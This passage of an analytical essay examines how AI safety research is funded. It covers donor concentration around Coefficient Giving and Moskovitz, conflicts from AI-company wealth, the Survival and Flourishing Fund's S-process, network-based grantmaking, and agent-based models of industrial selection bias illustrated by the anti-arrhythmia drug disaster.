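A bigger problem is that the table leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, what governments spend on bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and what universities pay in salaries. It also leaves out some philanthropy, such as the eight grants worth $7.1 million that the Future of Life Institute made in 2025. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records another $450,000 over two years for meetings of scientists on AI safety. Packard is an older foundation that few people associate with the field. If the missing sources together had spent as much as the listed funders in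 2025, Coefficient's share would have been 36 per cent rather than 72.

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts philanthropy for climate mitigation at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, and estimates that this was about twenty times the philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety, several times the $168 million that Coefficient committed that year. The ratio is loose, and different definitions of AI safety may explain the gap, but the estimate is a reason not to treat 72 per cent as Coefficient's share of the field. Coefficient still describes itself and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy, and asks other donors to correct the pair's blind spots. For example, it says it was slow to see that better AI models had made technical safety research more productive.

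Totals in dollars can also mislead someone at Marta's stage, because a $160 million grant to a new laboratory doesn't help an individual who needs $40,000. The Long-Term Future Fund, which specialised in small grants, made 100 to 200 a year until 2024. Its public database lists only 20 for 2025, and it closed in August 2026, when the Transformative AI Fund replaced it. Newcomers may therefore have had fewer places to ask for a small grant while the field's budget was growing. BlueDot then made more than a thousand small grants in 2026. But in September Coefficient handed its own career-transition programme over to BlueDot, so one organisation now runs two of the programmes Marta might have applied to.

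### Dependence on one donor

A field can have many funders while each organisation in it depends on one. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this point about global health, where Coefficient has given around $1 billion to the charity evaluator GiveWell to distribute. GiveWell could hardly act as a counterweight to Coefficient, even though it looks like a second large funder. The post proposes judging concentration by the number of funders, their size, and how much grantees rely on them. It estimates that Coefficient gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as almost any other funder. Manifund's 2025 figures are broadly consistent with this, except that Longview gave about a seventh as much as Coefficient.

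MATS, for example, received nearly all of its 2025 cash gifts from Coefficient and Good Ventures, according to its own accounts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $289,000 for it that year. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, has a longer list of supporters, but losing any of the smaller ones would make little difference to its budget. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, several individuals and two 2026 grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund totaling $646,000. Coefficient's latest grant to Epoch is $68 million over three years, or about $23 million a year.

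According to Coefficient Giving, many of its leading grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source such as Good Ventures. A dollar from another donor can then allow a grantee to accept roughly one more dollar from Good Ventures. This gives small donors some leverage, but it also magnifies the loss when a donor leaves. If an organisation limits Good Ventures to half its budget and another donor withdraws $1 million, the organisation must replace that money or also give up $1 million from Good Ventures.

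### Funds are not the same as donors

When the Survival and Flourishing Fund invited applications for 2026, it named Tallinn as the funder and estimated that all its rounds together would distribute $20 million to $40 million. The main round alone reached $63.13 million because Moskovitz joined, with Tallinn paying $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million. Moskovitz, whose fortune also supports Coefficient, is thus providing 46 per cent of the round, although a table of funds shows the Survival and Flourishing Fund as an alternative to Coefficient. Both men are also paying into Lightcone Commons.

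One can redo the 2026 calculation by donor, but only roughly. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, of which more than $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures. Suppose, then, that Moskovitz and Tuna supply four-fifths of Coefficient's expected $1 billion for AI safety. Adding Moskovitz's $29 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $5 million for Lightcone Commons brings the couple's contribution to $834 million, or 45 per cent of Manifund's total. If they supply all of Coefficient's money, their share is 56 per cent.

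The donors' share of funding and the fund's share matter for different risks. If Moskovitz and Tuna lost their fortune or their interest in the subject, the damage would depend on the donors' share, as it did with FTX. If Coefficient's staff had a mistaken idea of good research, the damage would depend on the fund's share, because they also advise other donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's outside evaluators can still consider an applicant whom Coefficient turns down, even if Moskovitz ends up paying for part of her grant, but their second opinion would not protect her if he stopped giving altogether.

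### Money for risks other than AI

Funding figures for other catastrophes are less complete, but the available ones are much smaller. Coefficient Giving spent $30 million on biosecurity in 2024, $65 million in 2025, and more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026. In 2025 it spent more than five times as much on AI as on biosecurity. In Cremer and Kemp's totals up to 2021, the ratio was about two to one.

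Tallinn's money also goes mostly to AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, which categorised the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recipients based on their websites, estimates that 86 per cent of the money went to AI and 7 per cent to biosecurity. The fund recommended $30,000, less than 0.1 per cent of the round, for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how people could eat if a nuclear winter or a similar catastrophe ruined harvests. In 2026 the fund added a round for work on climate change, with $2 million to $4 million to distribute.

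Longview runs a fund for nuclear weapons policy but publishes no total for it. Longview is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund. Donations for catastrophic risks in general can also go to work on AI. According to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026*, its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund directed more than $1 million to work on the risks of advanced AI in those six months.

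Donors may have good reasons for favoring AI, since it has advanced quickly and they may think it the greatest danger. Whatever their reasons, a young researcher who specializes in nuclear winter has fewer funders to approach than an equally able one who specializes in AI, and she may change subject even if no funder has turned her down.

### Wealth from AI companies

The next large donors may own shares in the companies whose products this field studies. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares, about $75 billion at that valuation, into a public benefit fund. Many employees are also likely to donate.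 The company will match their gifts by up to three to one, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026).

Nobody can rely on this money yet. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, used the last private share price and valued the same pledge about $32 billion lower than Canelakes did four weeks later. Anthropic's filing describes the founders' pledge as voluntary and revocable. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

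Olson (2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*) expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe has estimated the new charitable assets at $370 billion (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Berger said in the same article that the new charities would give away roughly $40 billion a year if they spent a tenth of their assets annually, as Ransohoff had modelled. Most of this may go to other causes. The OpenAI Foundation, for instance, is giving more than $125 million for health data (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026, *Public Data for Health*) and $50 million for 163 American community organisations (OpenAI Foundation, 2026, *Supporting Communities*). But existential risk research is small enough that even a tiny share would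 transform it. If Anthropic's founders gave the field 1 per cent of their pledge each year, that would be $1.1 billion, about what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

Donors who hold shares in AI companies can create a conflict of interest for the researchers they fund. Suppose a research group that tests AI models depends on donors who hold Anthropic shares, and it finds that Anthropic's next model is too dangerous to release. Publishing the result could delay the model and lower the share price, which would reduce the donors' wealth and the group's future budget. Even if the donors never interfere, that prospect could make the researchers reluctant to publish. The OpenAI Foundation raises the same concern because its wealth depends largely on OpenAI's success, and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs its AI resilience team. Until the foundation publishes its AI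 resilience grants, outsiders cannot check whether it supports OpenAI's critics.

AI companies already fund people who study their models. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists eleven groups that share more than $5 million. One of them, Apollo Research, tests models for deceptive behaviour. This suggests that companies will pay for research that might embarrass them, though it doesn't show how they would treat a grantee whose work had embarrassed them.

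Funders have responded in different ways. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. It had still raised more than $60 million in 2026 by August, so a funder can grow large without such donors. Coefficient announced a narrower rule in October 2026. When it or Good Ventures invests in an AI or biosecurity company, by default it gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its AI policy grants do not depend on the company's fortunes. The rule does not cover shares owned by outside donors whom Coefficient advises, so the conflict could return if Anthropic's staff become a large part of that group.

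Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and that he had "basically no idea" how much it would receive, because Anthropic's donors are separate individuals. Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the new money. Berger also argued that philanthropy should pay for safeguards because companies should not necessarily regulate themselves. That is a good argument for independent research, but also a reason to be cautious about donors whose wealth is still in the companies' shares. Selling the shares before giving largely removes this problem, at least for the money already given.

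Most of the money has yet to arrive and nobody knows whose careers it will help, so the case for worry rests on incentives so far. The new money's effect on concentration is also uncertain. If the new donors set up foundations with their own staff, researchers will have more sources of funding and more people to persuade. If the donors give through Coefficient instead, the field will depend less on Moskovitz and Tuna but more on the judgement of Coefficient's grantmakers.

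## How do grantmakers and personal networks decide who gets a start?

Most of the money in AI safety probably goes to people and organisations that funders sought out. Of the thirteen funders that Manifund lists, only six take general applications. By Manifund's estimates, those six will account for about $142 million in 2026, or 8 per cent of the expected total. Coefficient Giving, with 54 per cent, finds most of its recipients itself but also publishes calls for proposals on set topics. The other 38 per cent comes from six funders that had neither a general application form nor an open call at the start of November.

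Besides searching and inviting applications, a funder can give budgets to people it trusts and let them choose the grantees. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does this and publishes an unusual amount about how it makes decisions.

### Funders who go looking

Coefficient's staff usually find grants through their own research. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit that works on AI misuse and on cooperation between AI systems, accepts proposals by email but does not respond to most of them. The Astralis Foundation does not take unsolicited requests.

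A grantmaker who searches for candidates can decide what the field lacks and approach someone who had never thought of applying, and nobody spends weeks on a proposal that had no chance. But grantmakers can only approach people they have heard of, who have usually published something, spoken at the right conference, or worked for someone the grantmaker knows. Marta's professors in Porto may think highly of her, but they probably don't know anyone at Coefficient.

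These funders do sometimes hold open calls. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) invited proposals, in collaboration with Macroscopic, on how countries other than the United States and China could help make AI safe. The organisers had about $10 million to give, asked for an initial form that took under an hour, and expected to make final decisions within eight weeks. They planned to make most grants between $100,000 and $2 million, which suits an organisation better than a newcomer. Coefficient's own calls also tend to suit organisations now that BlueDot runs its career grants. They cover training programmes and events, and a scheme called Project Tailwind offers founders of new AI safety organisations from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

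### Open applications

Individuals at the start of a career are better served by the funders with an open form. Manifund gives these terms for some of them:

| Programme | Usual size | What the applicant sends | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | 15-minute form | 5 days on average |
| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | $20,000 to $200,000 | 45-minute form | 12 days on average |
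| BlueDot Seed Grants | $20,000 to $200,000 | 45-minute form | About 4 weeks |
| Falcon Fund | $25,000 to $150,000 | Public proposal on Manifund | About a week |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not published | One to three pages and a CV | First response within 21 days |
| Transformative AI Fund | $10,000 to $150,000 | Online form | 6 to 8 weeks, longer at present |

Quick funding decisions matter most to people without savings, who may have to take another job while they wait. BlueDot's Rapid Grants largely remove the wait for small sums. But its career grants go to people who can show recent work, which newcomers usually have to do before anyone pays them for it. Prizes have the same drawback. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on keeping AI systems open to correction, has paid out $75,000 in prizes for existing work. Winners don't need contacts, because the judges can look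 at their work, but they must have been able to afford to do it first.

Grant rounds that are open to anyone can be as competitive as selective fellowships. In 2026 grantmaking.ai, an initiative housed at Manifund, distributed $1 million among 33 projects out of 581 applications. That is a success rate of 5.7 per cent, about the same as MATS's for the summer of 2026. Reviewers had endorsed 91 of the applications, so at least 58 endorsed applications received nothing. If those applications were similar in quality, whether a reviewer had heard of the applicant could easily have made the difference, though the published totals don't show whether it did.

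Some open calls favour applicants who can work in a particular place. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers grants along with office space and computing power, and gives priority to projects whose members want to work in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin. This preference may be reasonable, since people who share an office can help one another, but it disadvantages anyone who cannot move to either city.

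A first small grant can also help someone get noticed by the funders who search for people to fund. BlueDot, for example, offers Seed Grant recipients introductions to Coefficient and Longview. The open route may therefore have a larger effect on careers than its 8 per cent share of the money would lead one to expect.

### The S-process, step by step

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses the S-process (the "S" stands for simulation) to combine several evaluators' judgements into grant recommendations. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2025) reports that Jaan Tallinn created the fund largely to avoid making donation decisions himself, so that he could talk to people without constantly wondering whether they were after his money.

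Applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund start with an online form. Charities and companies can apply directly, but the fund cannot recommend money for an independent researcher unless she has a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives the grant on her behalf. A newcomer working alone must therefore persuade a charity to sponsor her before she can apply.

The form also serves as a request for a speculation grant, a quick grant from one of about 40 "speculators" chosen by Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers. An applicant who gets a speculation grant is guaranteed a place in the next full round. Evaluators can add an application that no speculator has backed, but they rarely do. The fund reports that over 95 per cent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. That figure doesn't show what share of all applicants get one, because it leaves out applications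 that were never evaluated.

A speculation grant can be small. In 2025 PIBBSS, a research organisation, received one of $20,000 and then a recommendation for $1,014,000 in the full round. SecureBio also started with $20,000 and ended with $754,000.

Speculators have a reason to choose carefully, because their future budgets depend on how evaluators rate their grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (2025) explains the rule with a hypothetical speculator, Alice, who uses $50,000 of her $200,000 budget on one grant, leaving $150,000. In the next round, the evaluators' ratings give that grant a value relative to the most valuable dollar in the round. If each of Alice's dollars was worth 66 cents on that scale, her grant is valued at $33,000. Tallinn decides how generously to refill speculators' budgets by setting a multiplier. If he sets it at three, Alice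 gets back $99,000, which brings her budget to $249,000. Her budget would have shrunk if the evaluators had valued her grant at less than about $16,700, a third of its cost.

So a speculator who wants to keep her influence has to predict what the next evaluators will like. If they judge well, speculators with good judgement get larger budgets. If they all overlook the same kind of promising person, a speculator who backs one loses part of her budget. Alice can still make such grants, and a real speculator with a typical budget of $400,000 could afford a few.

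The donors next agree on four to twelve evaluators for each round, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*. In 2025 there were twelve, with six in the main track and three each in the freedom and fairness tracks. They look over all the applications and investigate some more closely. For each applicant, an evaluator enters a curve showing how much good she thinks each additional dollar would do. The curve might start high and reach zero at $300,000 if she thinks the group could not use more than that. The evaluators discuss the applicants over several meetings and revise their curves as they go. Tallinn enters his own curves to show how far he wants to rely on each evaluator.

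The software then simulates the evaluators spending their shares of the money on whatever they value most. Suppose five evaluators each control $100,000, and one thinks an odd project is the best on the list, while the other four think it is worthless. A majority vote would reject the project, but in the S-process its one supporter can still fund it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says it designed the system to favour applications that at least one evaluator is excited about. In 2025, 33 of its 88 recommendations drew on evaluators from only one of the three tracks. Tallinn can then adjust the amounts and has the final say.

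This design should help unusual applicants if they reach the evaluators. Most who do receive some funding. In 2025 the evaluators saw about 120 proposals and the fund recommended 88 grants, and in 2026 they saw about 200 and it recommended 115. The harder selection probably comes earlier, when an applicant has to hear about the fund, find a sponsor and interest a speculator. Eighteen of the roughly 40 speculators are publicly named, and six of those list an email address. All the speculators can see a stranger's form, but someone who already knows one can also explain the project in person.

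Evaluators have little time for each application. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, an evaluator from the 2026 round complains that the fund promised 30 hours of work but required much more. The evaluator read no application in full because they were so long, and found that other evaluators often relied on AI summaries. The fund's staff replied that evaluators had to skim all 200 proposals but form opinions on only 50, and could divide the closer work among themselves. Staff also defended the long form, saying a shorter one would attract more careless applications. One commenter, used to applications of over 100 pages at the US National Institutes of Health, found the fund's form much easier.

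Mowshowitz, who has been an evaluator three times, worked well beyond the required hours in 2024 and 2025 and still concluded that "substantial reliance on heuristics was inevitable". An evaluator short of time will find it easier to judge a group whose work she has followed for years than one she knows only from its application. Evaluators' personal priorities matter too. In 2025 Mowshowitz gave low priority to developing talent because he saw plenty of good direct work to fund and expected others to support training. That was a reasonable division of labour, but it would have left newcomers dependent on the other evaluators' interest in training.

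### When the evaluators' own organisations apply

The same people often serve on several panels. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) names six evaluators, three of whom served again in 2025. Of the nine evaluators named in 2025, five were also speculators. At least six of the fifteen evaluators listed in November by Lightcone Commons, a platform with a similar process that launched in 2026, had been speculators or evaluators for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. An applicant who had failed to impress those six would face them again, along with up to nine people who might see her work differently.

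Some evaluators work for organisations that apply. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, served in the main track in 2025, and their institute received the third-largest recommendation of that round, $1.61 million. Evaluators must declare such ties. In the 2021 round, a person with a conflict could answer questions about the organisation but could not join the discussion or direct money to it.

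The 2025 figures are consistent with such a rule. The main track, where Bourgon and Soares sat, gave their institute $46,000, while the freedom track gave it $1.56 million. Mowshowitz sits on the board of the Center for Applied Rationality, the former parent of Lightcone Infrastructure, and discloses this when he names Lightcone as his favourite place to donate. His track recommended $26,000 for Lightcone, and the main track recommended $1.25 million.

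Recusal seems to have kept evaluators from directing large sums to their own organisations, but their colleagues had still been meeting with them for months. The other evaluators probably knew more about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute than about most applicants, and may have found it awkward to give it a low rating, although the published figures don't show that this affected their decisions. Recusal also does little to reduce an organisation's funding when another evaluator likes its work, because one enthusiastic evaluator is enough to get it funded. Similarly, when an evaluator has also made speculation grants, the fund removes her ratings before calculating how much those grants add to her budget.

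In 2026 the fund went further in drawing on organisations in the field, inviting nine of them to comment on 30 to 35 proposals whose balance of benefit and harm was disputed. Of the four it has named, three had received recommendations from the fund in 2025: the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. These three were therefore advising on proposals that could compete with their own for the same donors' money. The panel cannot approve or veto grants, and the fund has said that earlier messages wrongly suggested it could.

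Academic reviewers also judge their rivals, and excluding everyone with a tie to an applicant would leave few people who understood the work. But disclosure is a limited remedy here, because three of the twelve evaluators in 2025 were anonymous, as were more than half of the speculators. Anonymity protects them from lobbying and from the anger of people they turn down, but it prevents applicants from checking for conflicts of interest.

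### Fellowships, offices and references

Newcomers without friends in the field often make them through training. Paid research fellowships, such as MATS and the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, introduce them to people who can later recommend them for a job. In a Coefficient Giving survey, more than 60 per cent of respondents named a specific field-building project as important to their route into the field.

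That is good evidence that these projects form part of many successful careers, but weaker evidence that they created those careers. People who tried to enter the field and gave up are unlikely to appear in such a survey, and someone talented enough to win a place at MATS might have found another way in. Coefficient also pays for much of this training, so it has an interest in the answer. Programmes' own figures are similarly limited, because some of the people they count would surely have changed careers or raised money anyway. Halcyon Futures, which helps to start organisations in AI safety and biosecurity, counts 200 career transitions that it has supported, and BlueDot reports that the 50 past participants in its five-day Incubator Week have together raised more than $10 million from outside funders.

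Fellowships can offset some of the advantages of wealth. MATS covers its fellows' costs, so they don't need rich parents to spend twelve weeks in Berkeley. But they do need to be free to leave home for that long and to risk a career with no guaranteed next step. The people most able to do this are young, have no children and can return to a well-paid job if it goes badly.

Shared offices and venues extend the same contacts beyond the fellowship. BlueDot is building a campus for more than 200 people in San Francisco. Lightcone Infrastructure runs Lighthaven, an event venue in Berkeley, where Mowshowitz says he consistently meets fantastic people. A researcher who works nearby can meet a future employer at lunch, which gives the employer a better basis than a CV for judging her when a job comes up. Someone in Nairobi has fewer such chances. Funders have responded by supporting local hubs. In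 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $369,000 for the ILINA Program, which is based in Nairobi, and $336,000 for the Singapore AI Safety Hub. Such hubs may help people build a reputation locally, but people who live elsewhere still make most of the decisions about the largest grants.

### Learning the community's language

In a 2024 qualitative study, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy looked at how this community reproduces itself. They examined four settings where people in AI safety form ties and develop ideas: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

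On their account, recruitment and research strengthen each other. A student might learn from a forum which questions matter, take a career adviser's suggestion about where to work on them, and publish results that people discuss on the same forum. The next student then finds a larger literature and a clearer career path. Because members go on to work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, their ideas also reach people who have never visited the forum.

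If this is right, the process selects for fluency in the field's vocabulary as well as ability. Using that vocabulary shows a reviewer that an applicant has done the reading, so a historian who makes the same point as other applicants in the language of her own discipline may look uninformed, even if she has thought about it longer. The forums are also closely tied to the funding. Lightcone Infrastructure runs both LessWrong, one of the main forums, and Lightcone Commons.

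A defender of the field could reply that every discipline works this way. Economists also have their own jargon, conferences and prizes, and they hire people who have mastered them. A shared vocabulary saves time, and newcomers can learn this one free online. Ahmed and her colleagues did not examine parallel communities such as AI ethics in depth, so their study cannot show that AI safety is more closed than its neighbours. They also did not count applicants who failed because they wrote in the wrong style. But they make a good case that the institutions that recruit people into AI safety also influence what the field's members regard as good work, which would make it harder for the field to notice if it were turning away people with better methods.

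### Why grantmakers trust people they know

A good grantmaker has several reasons to use personal referrals, despite their bad reputation. The most obvious is speed, since a phone call to a trusted colleague takes ten minutes and a panel may take months. Referrals can also provide information that an application form would miss. A mentor who has worked beside someone for twelve weeks knows whether that person checks her results and gives up on bad ideas. In a young field with few journals and no settled tests of quality, that may be the best information anyone has.

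Referral can also help people whom formal criteria would exclude. For example, a mentor can vouch for a programmer with no degree. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculators, helped found the study of AI risk without having attended high school or college, and he would have been excluded if the field had relied on credentials from the start.

Mowshowitz adds an argument from adverse selection. The best widely known opportunities have probably been funded already, so those that remain are unfunded partly because other donors passed them over. Donors avoid this problem when they know of someone promising and know that others haven't heard of her, so Mowshowitz advises people to give where they have local knowledge. The advice works best when donors have different friends. If most of them live in Berkeley and go to the same events, their local knowledge will lead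 them to the same candidates, and if they also trust one another's recommendations, many of them can repeat the same mistake.

A rough calculation shows that personal recommendations can be more accurate than applications but find fewer of the excellent people. Suppose 1,000 people want grants and 100 of them would do excellent work. A grantmaker who reads short applications judges each person correctly 80 per cent of the time. She will pass 80 of the excellent people and 180 of the other 900, so only 31 per cent of those she passes are excellent. Suppose instead that she relies on contacts who know 200 of the applicants, 20 of them excellent, and judge 95 per cent of them correctly. They will recommend 19 excellent people and 9 others, so 68 per cent of their recommendations are excellent.

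If the grantmaker has 28 grants to give, she should rely on her contacts. She will fund 19 excellent researchers, compared with about nine if she picked at random from the applications that passed her review. But the 80 excellent people her contacts don't know will get nothing.

If a grantmaker's budget grows to 150 grants and her contacts can fill only 28 of them, she will have to choose the other 122 recipients from among strangers. Relying on personal networks made more sense when the field had little money and most people in it knew one another. Now that budgets are growing much faster than anyone's network, grantmakers have more to gain from learning to judge people they have never met.

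## Can funding shift a field's views without changing anyone's mind?

Grantmakers who learn to judge strangers must still decide which methods look promising. The philosophers Holman and Bruner (2017) argue in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* that this choice alone can lead a field to a false conclusion, even if the money never affects how any researcher thinks. In what they call industrial selection, a sponsor finds researchers whose methods already suit it and pays them to do more of the same. This can be a form of structural selection, because nobody has to decide to exclude anyone. They support the argument with a computer model and a disaster in heart medicine.

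### A quick way to test heart drugs

In the late 1970s cardiologists knew that people with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die of cardiac arrest. Bernard Lown of Harvard proposed that suppressing the extra beats with drugs might save lives. He also warned that the drugs could worsen a patient's heart rhythm, and that most people with extra beats needed no treatment. His group treated only high-risk patients and judged a drug by whether those patients survived. Two other cardiologists, Joel Morganroth and Stanford's Winkle, had higher hopes for the drugs and measured whether the drugs reduced the extra beats. This took days or weeks, whereas counting deaths took years and cost far more.

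Drug companies looking for academic partners approached researchers like Morganroth and Winkle. When manufacturers held a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should judge the drugs, they had Morganroth chair it. One speaker there argued that measuring deaths was "unreasonably expensive". Suppressing extra heartbeats gradually became the usual measure of success, even among researchers without industry money. Sponsored researchers published many papers, wrote textbooks and sat on FDA advisory panels. Holman and Bruner stress that Morganroth held the same views before and after he worked with the companies.

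A large trial finally counted deaths. Doctors gave heart attack patients encainide, flecainide or a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent), according to Journal Watch (1991). The trial included only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, according to its final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* (1991), so the drugs had passed the quick test in all of them.

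The number of people the drugs killed outside the trial is disputed. Holman and Bruner repeat an estimate of tens or even hundreds of thousands. Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, compared drug sales with national death rates from coronary disease and found that the death rates did not rise when sales peaked. They concluded that the data ruled out 6,000 to 25,000 extra deaths a year. Their study is consistent with the trial but is a good reason to doubt the larger estimates.

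Winkle's experience complicates the claim that the companies merely selected researchers. Holman (2015) reports in *The Fundamental Antagonism* that one of Winkle's patients on encainide developed a rapid heartbeat that was extremely hard to reverse. Winkle reviewed the 140 other patients he had treated with the drug and found ten more serious incidents, some of them fatal. Three journals rejected his paper before a fourth, whose editor he knew, published it. 3M, which made flecainide, then broke off talks with him about future trials, and no company hired him for research again. Holman and Bruner write that companies "merely canceled their contracts with him", but these decisions were about one person and apparently made because of his findings, so they look like overt exclusion. They could also have had a chilling effect on any colleague who heard about them.

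The companies also promoted their favoured results. According to Holman, 3M published the same dosing trial six times with different academics as lead authors. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann 2021), which draws on Holman's work, says that Morganroth used his position as chair to prevent critical discussion at the conference. Promotion and selection can reinforce each other. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) points out that a sponsor that has paid for more favourable studies also has more of them to publicise. Because the companies used both methods, the drug case can't show how much selection alone would have achieved.

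### Twenty researchers and two treatments

Holman and Bruner isolate selection in an agent-based model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) describes such models as computer simulations in which individuals follow formal rules, so that researchers can study what happens to the group. This one adapts an earlier model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman. Twenty researchers compare two options, which one can think of as no treatment, with a true success rate of 0.5, and a drug, with a true success rate of 0.45. No treatment is therefore better. The model then works as follows:

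1. Each researcher has her own method, which gives her own success rates for the two options. These vary randomly around 0.5 and 0.45, because researchers may define success differently.
2. In every round, each researcher tests whichever option she currently believes is better. Researchers differ in how much they can do, from 50 to 100 trials a round.
3. She then revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with.
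4. The sponsor funds anyone whose method flatters the drug by more than 0.03, meaning that it gives the drug a success rate above 0.48. A grant pays for extra trials in each round, 20 in one version and 100 in another.
5. In each round there is a 2 per cent chance that one researcher, picked at random, leaves. A newcomer arrives with random beliefs and copies an existing researcher's method. The chance of copying any given researcher equals that researcher's share of the total output.

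People in this model change their minds in response to evidence. A grant lets a researcher produce more results, but it doesn't change her method or how she weighs evidence.

The number of researchers the sponsor can fund depends on how much their methods vary. If the researchers' success rates have a standard deviation of five percentage points, about 27 per cent of methods will qualify for the sponsor's money, or five or six researchers out of twenty. About 24 per cent of methods will make the drug look better than no treatment, so the researchers who use them are wrong even before the sponsor funds anyone.

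Now suppose all twenty run 75 trials each, 1,500 in total, and five of them use methods the sponsor likes. These five run 25 per cent of the trials, so a newcomer has a 25 per cent chance of learning a method like theirs. If the sponsor pays each of the five to run 100 more, they run 875 of the 2,000 trials, and the newcomer's chance rises to about 44 per cent. With only 20 extra trials each, it would rise to about 30 per cent.

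The effect builds up because a newcomer who copies a sponsored method also qualifies for the sponsor's money. With the larger grants, and ignoring luck, the sponsored group would grow from five to about nine after twenty departures and to about thirteen after forty. Departures are rare in the model, so this growth takes many rounds. The grants affect beliefs much sooner, since the original five members immediately supply 44 per cent of the results.

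In the simulations, even small grants made the community much less likely to settle on the better option, and larger grants made it less likely still. Variety in the researchers' methods also did harm. If all twenty researchers used the same method, the sponsor would have nobody to select. With moderate variety, the community often chose the drug even without a sponsor, because methods that favored it could spread by chance.

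### When a second funder makes things worse

Holman and Bruner added a funder with no stake in the drug, modelled on a public agency such as the US National Science Foundation. They found that its effect on the damage depended on how it chose people to fund.

Under the first policy, the agency funds every researcher who runs more than 75 trials a round. Unsponsored researchers are spread evenly between 50 and 100 trials, so half of them qualify. The sponsor's smaller grant adds 20 trials, which raises its group's range to between 70 and 120, and 90 per cent of that group qualify. If each agency grant pays for another 100 trials, the five sponsored researchers will average 185 trials and the other fifteen will average 125. The five then produce 33 per cent of all the output, compared with 30 per cent before the agency's grants. The agency meant to reward productive scientists, but it also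 rewarded them for having a sponsor. In the simulations, this policy made the bias worse.

Under the second policy, the agency ignores the trials the sponsor paid for. Half of each group now qualifies, so the sponsored five average 145 trials and produce 28 per cent of the output. Both groups receive the same average boost, which makes the sponsor's extra 20 trials matter less. This policy made the simulated community considerably more accurate.

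The second policy would be hard to apply. A scientist's sponsored papers may be her best, and an agency that ignored them would know less about her ability. It would also need to know which papers had sponsors. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) found that 49 per cent of 295 papers in leading journals had industry ties that should have been disclosed, but only 20 per cent of the 295 disclosed any. An agency that relied on these disclosures would have missed more than half of the ties. Many of the sponsored heart researchers also held grants from the US National Institutes of Health, so a second funder may have rewarded sponsored work there too.

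### A sponsor that has to learn

Holman and Bruner's model unrealistically assumes that the sponsor knows the success rate of each researcher's method from the start. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, built a version in which the sponsor has to learn these rates. It contains 100 scientists and a true hypothesis that the sponsor wants them to reject. Each scientist's method confirms the hypothesis at a fixed rate, and the rates vary around an average of 55 per cent.

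In each of 400 cycles, the sponsor chooses whom to fund and looks at the results. It becomes more likely to fund a scientist again after a result it likes, and less likely after one it dislikes. It makes half of its choices at random to avoid committing too early to someone who had a lucky run. Every scientist adds the new results to her own running tally for and against the hypothesis, and believes whichever side is ahead.

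This sponsor could still mislead the community, and could push the scientists towards the false conclusion when methods varied widely. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto also tried a funder that chose entirely at random. When it was the only funder, the scientists did much better, and in one set of runs they all came to believe the truth. When both funders were active, the scientists took longer on average to agree on the truth, and in some runs they never did. Random funding therefore weakened the bias but did not always remove it.

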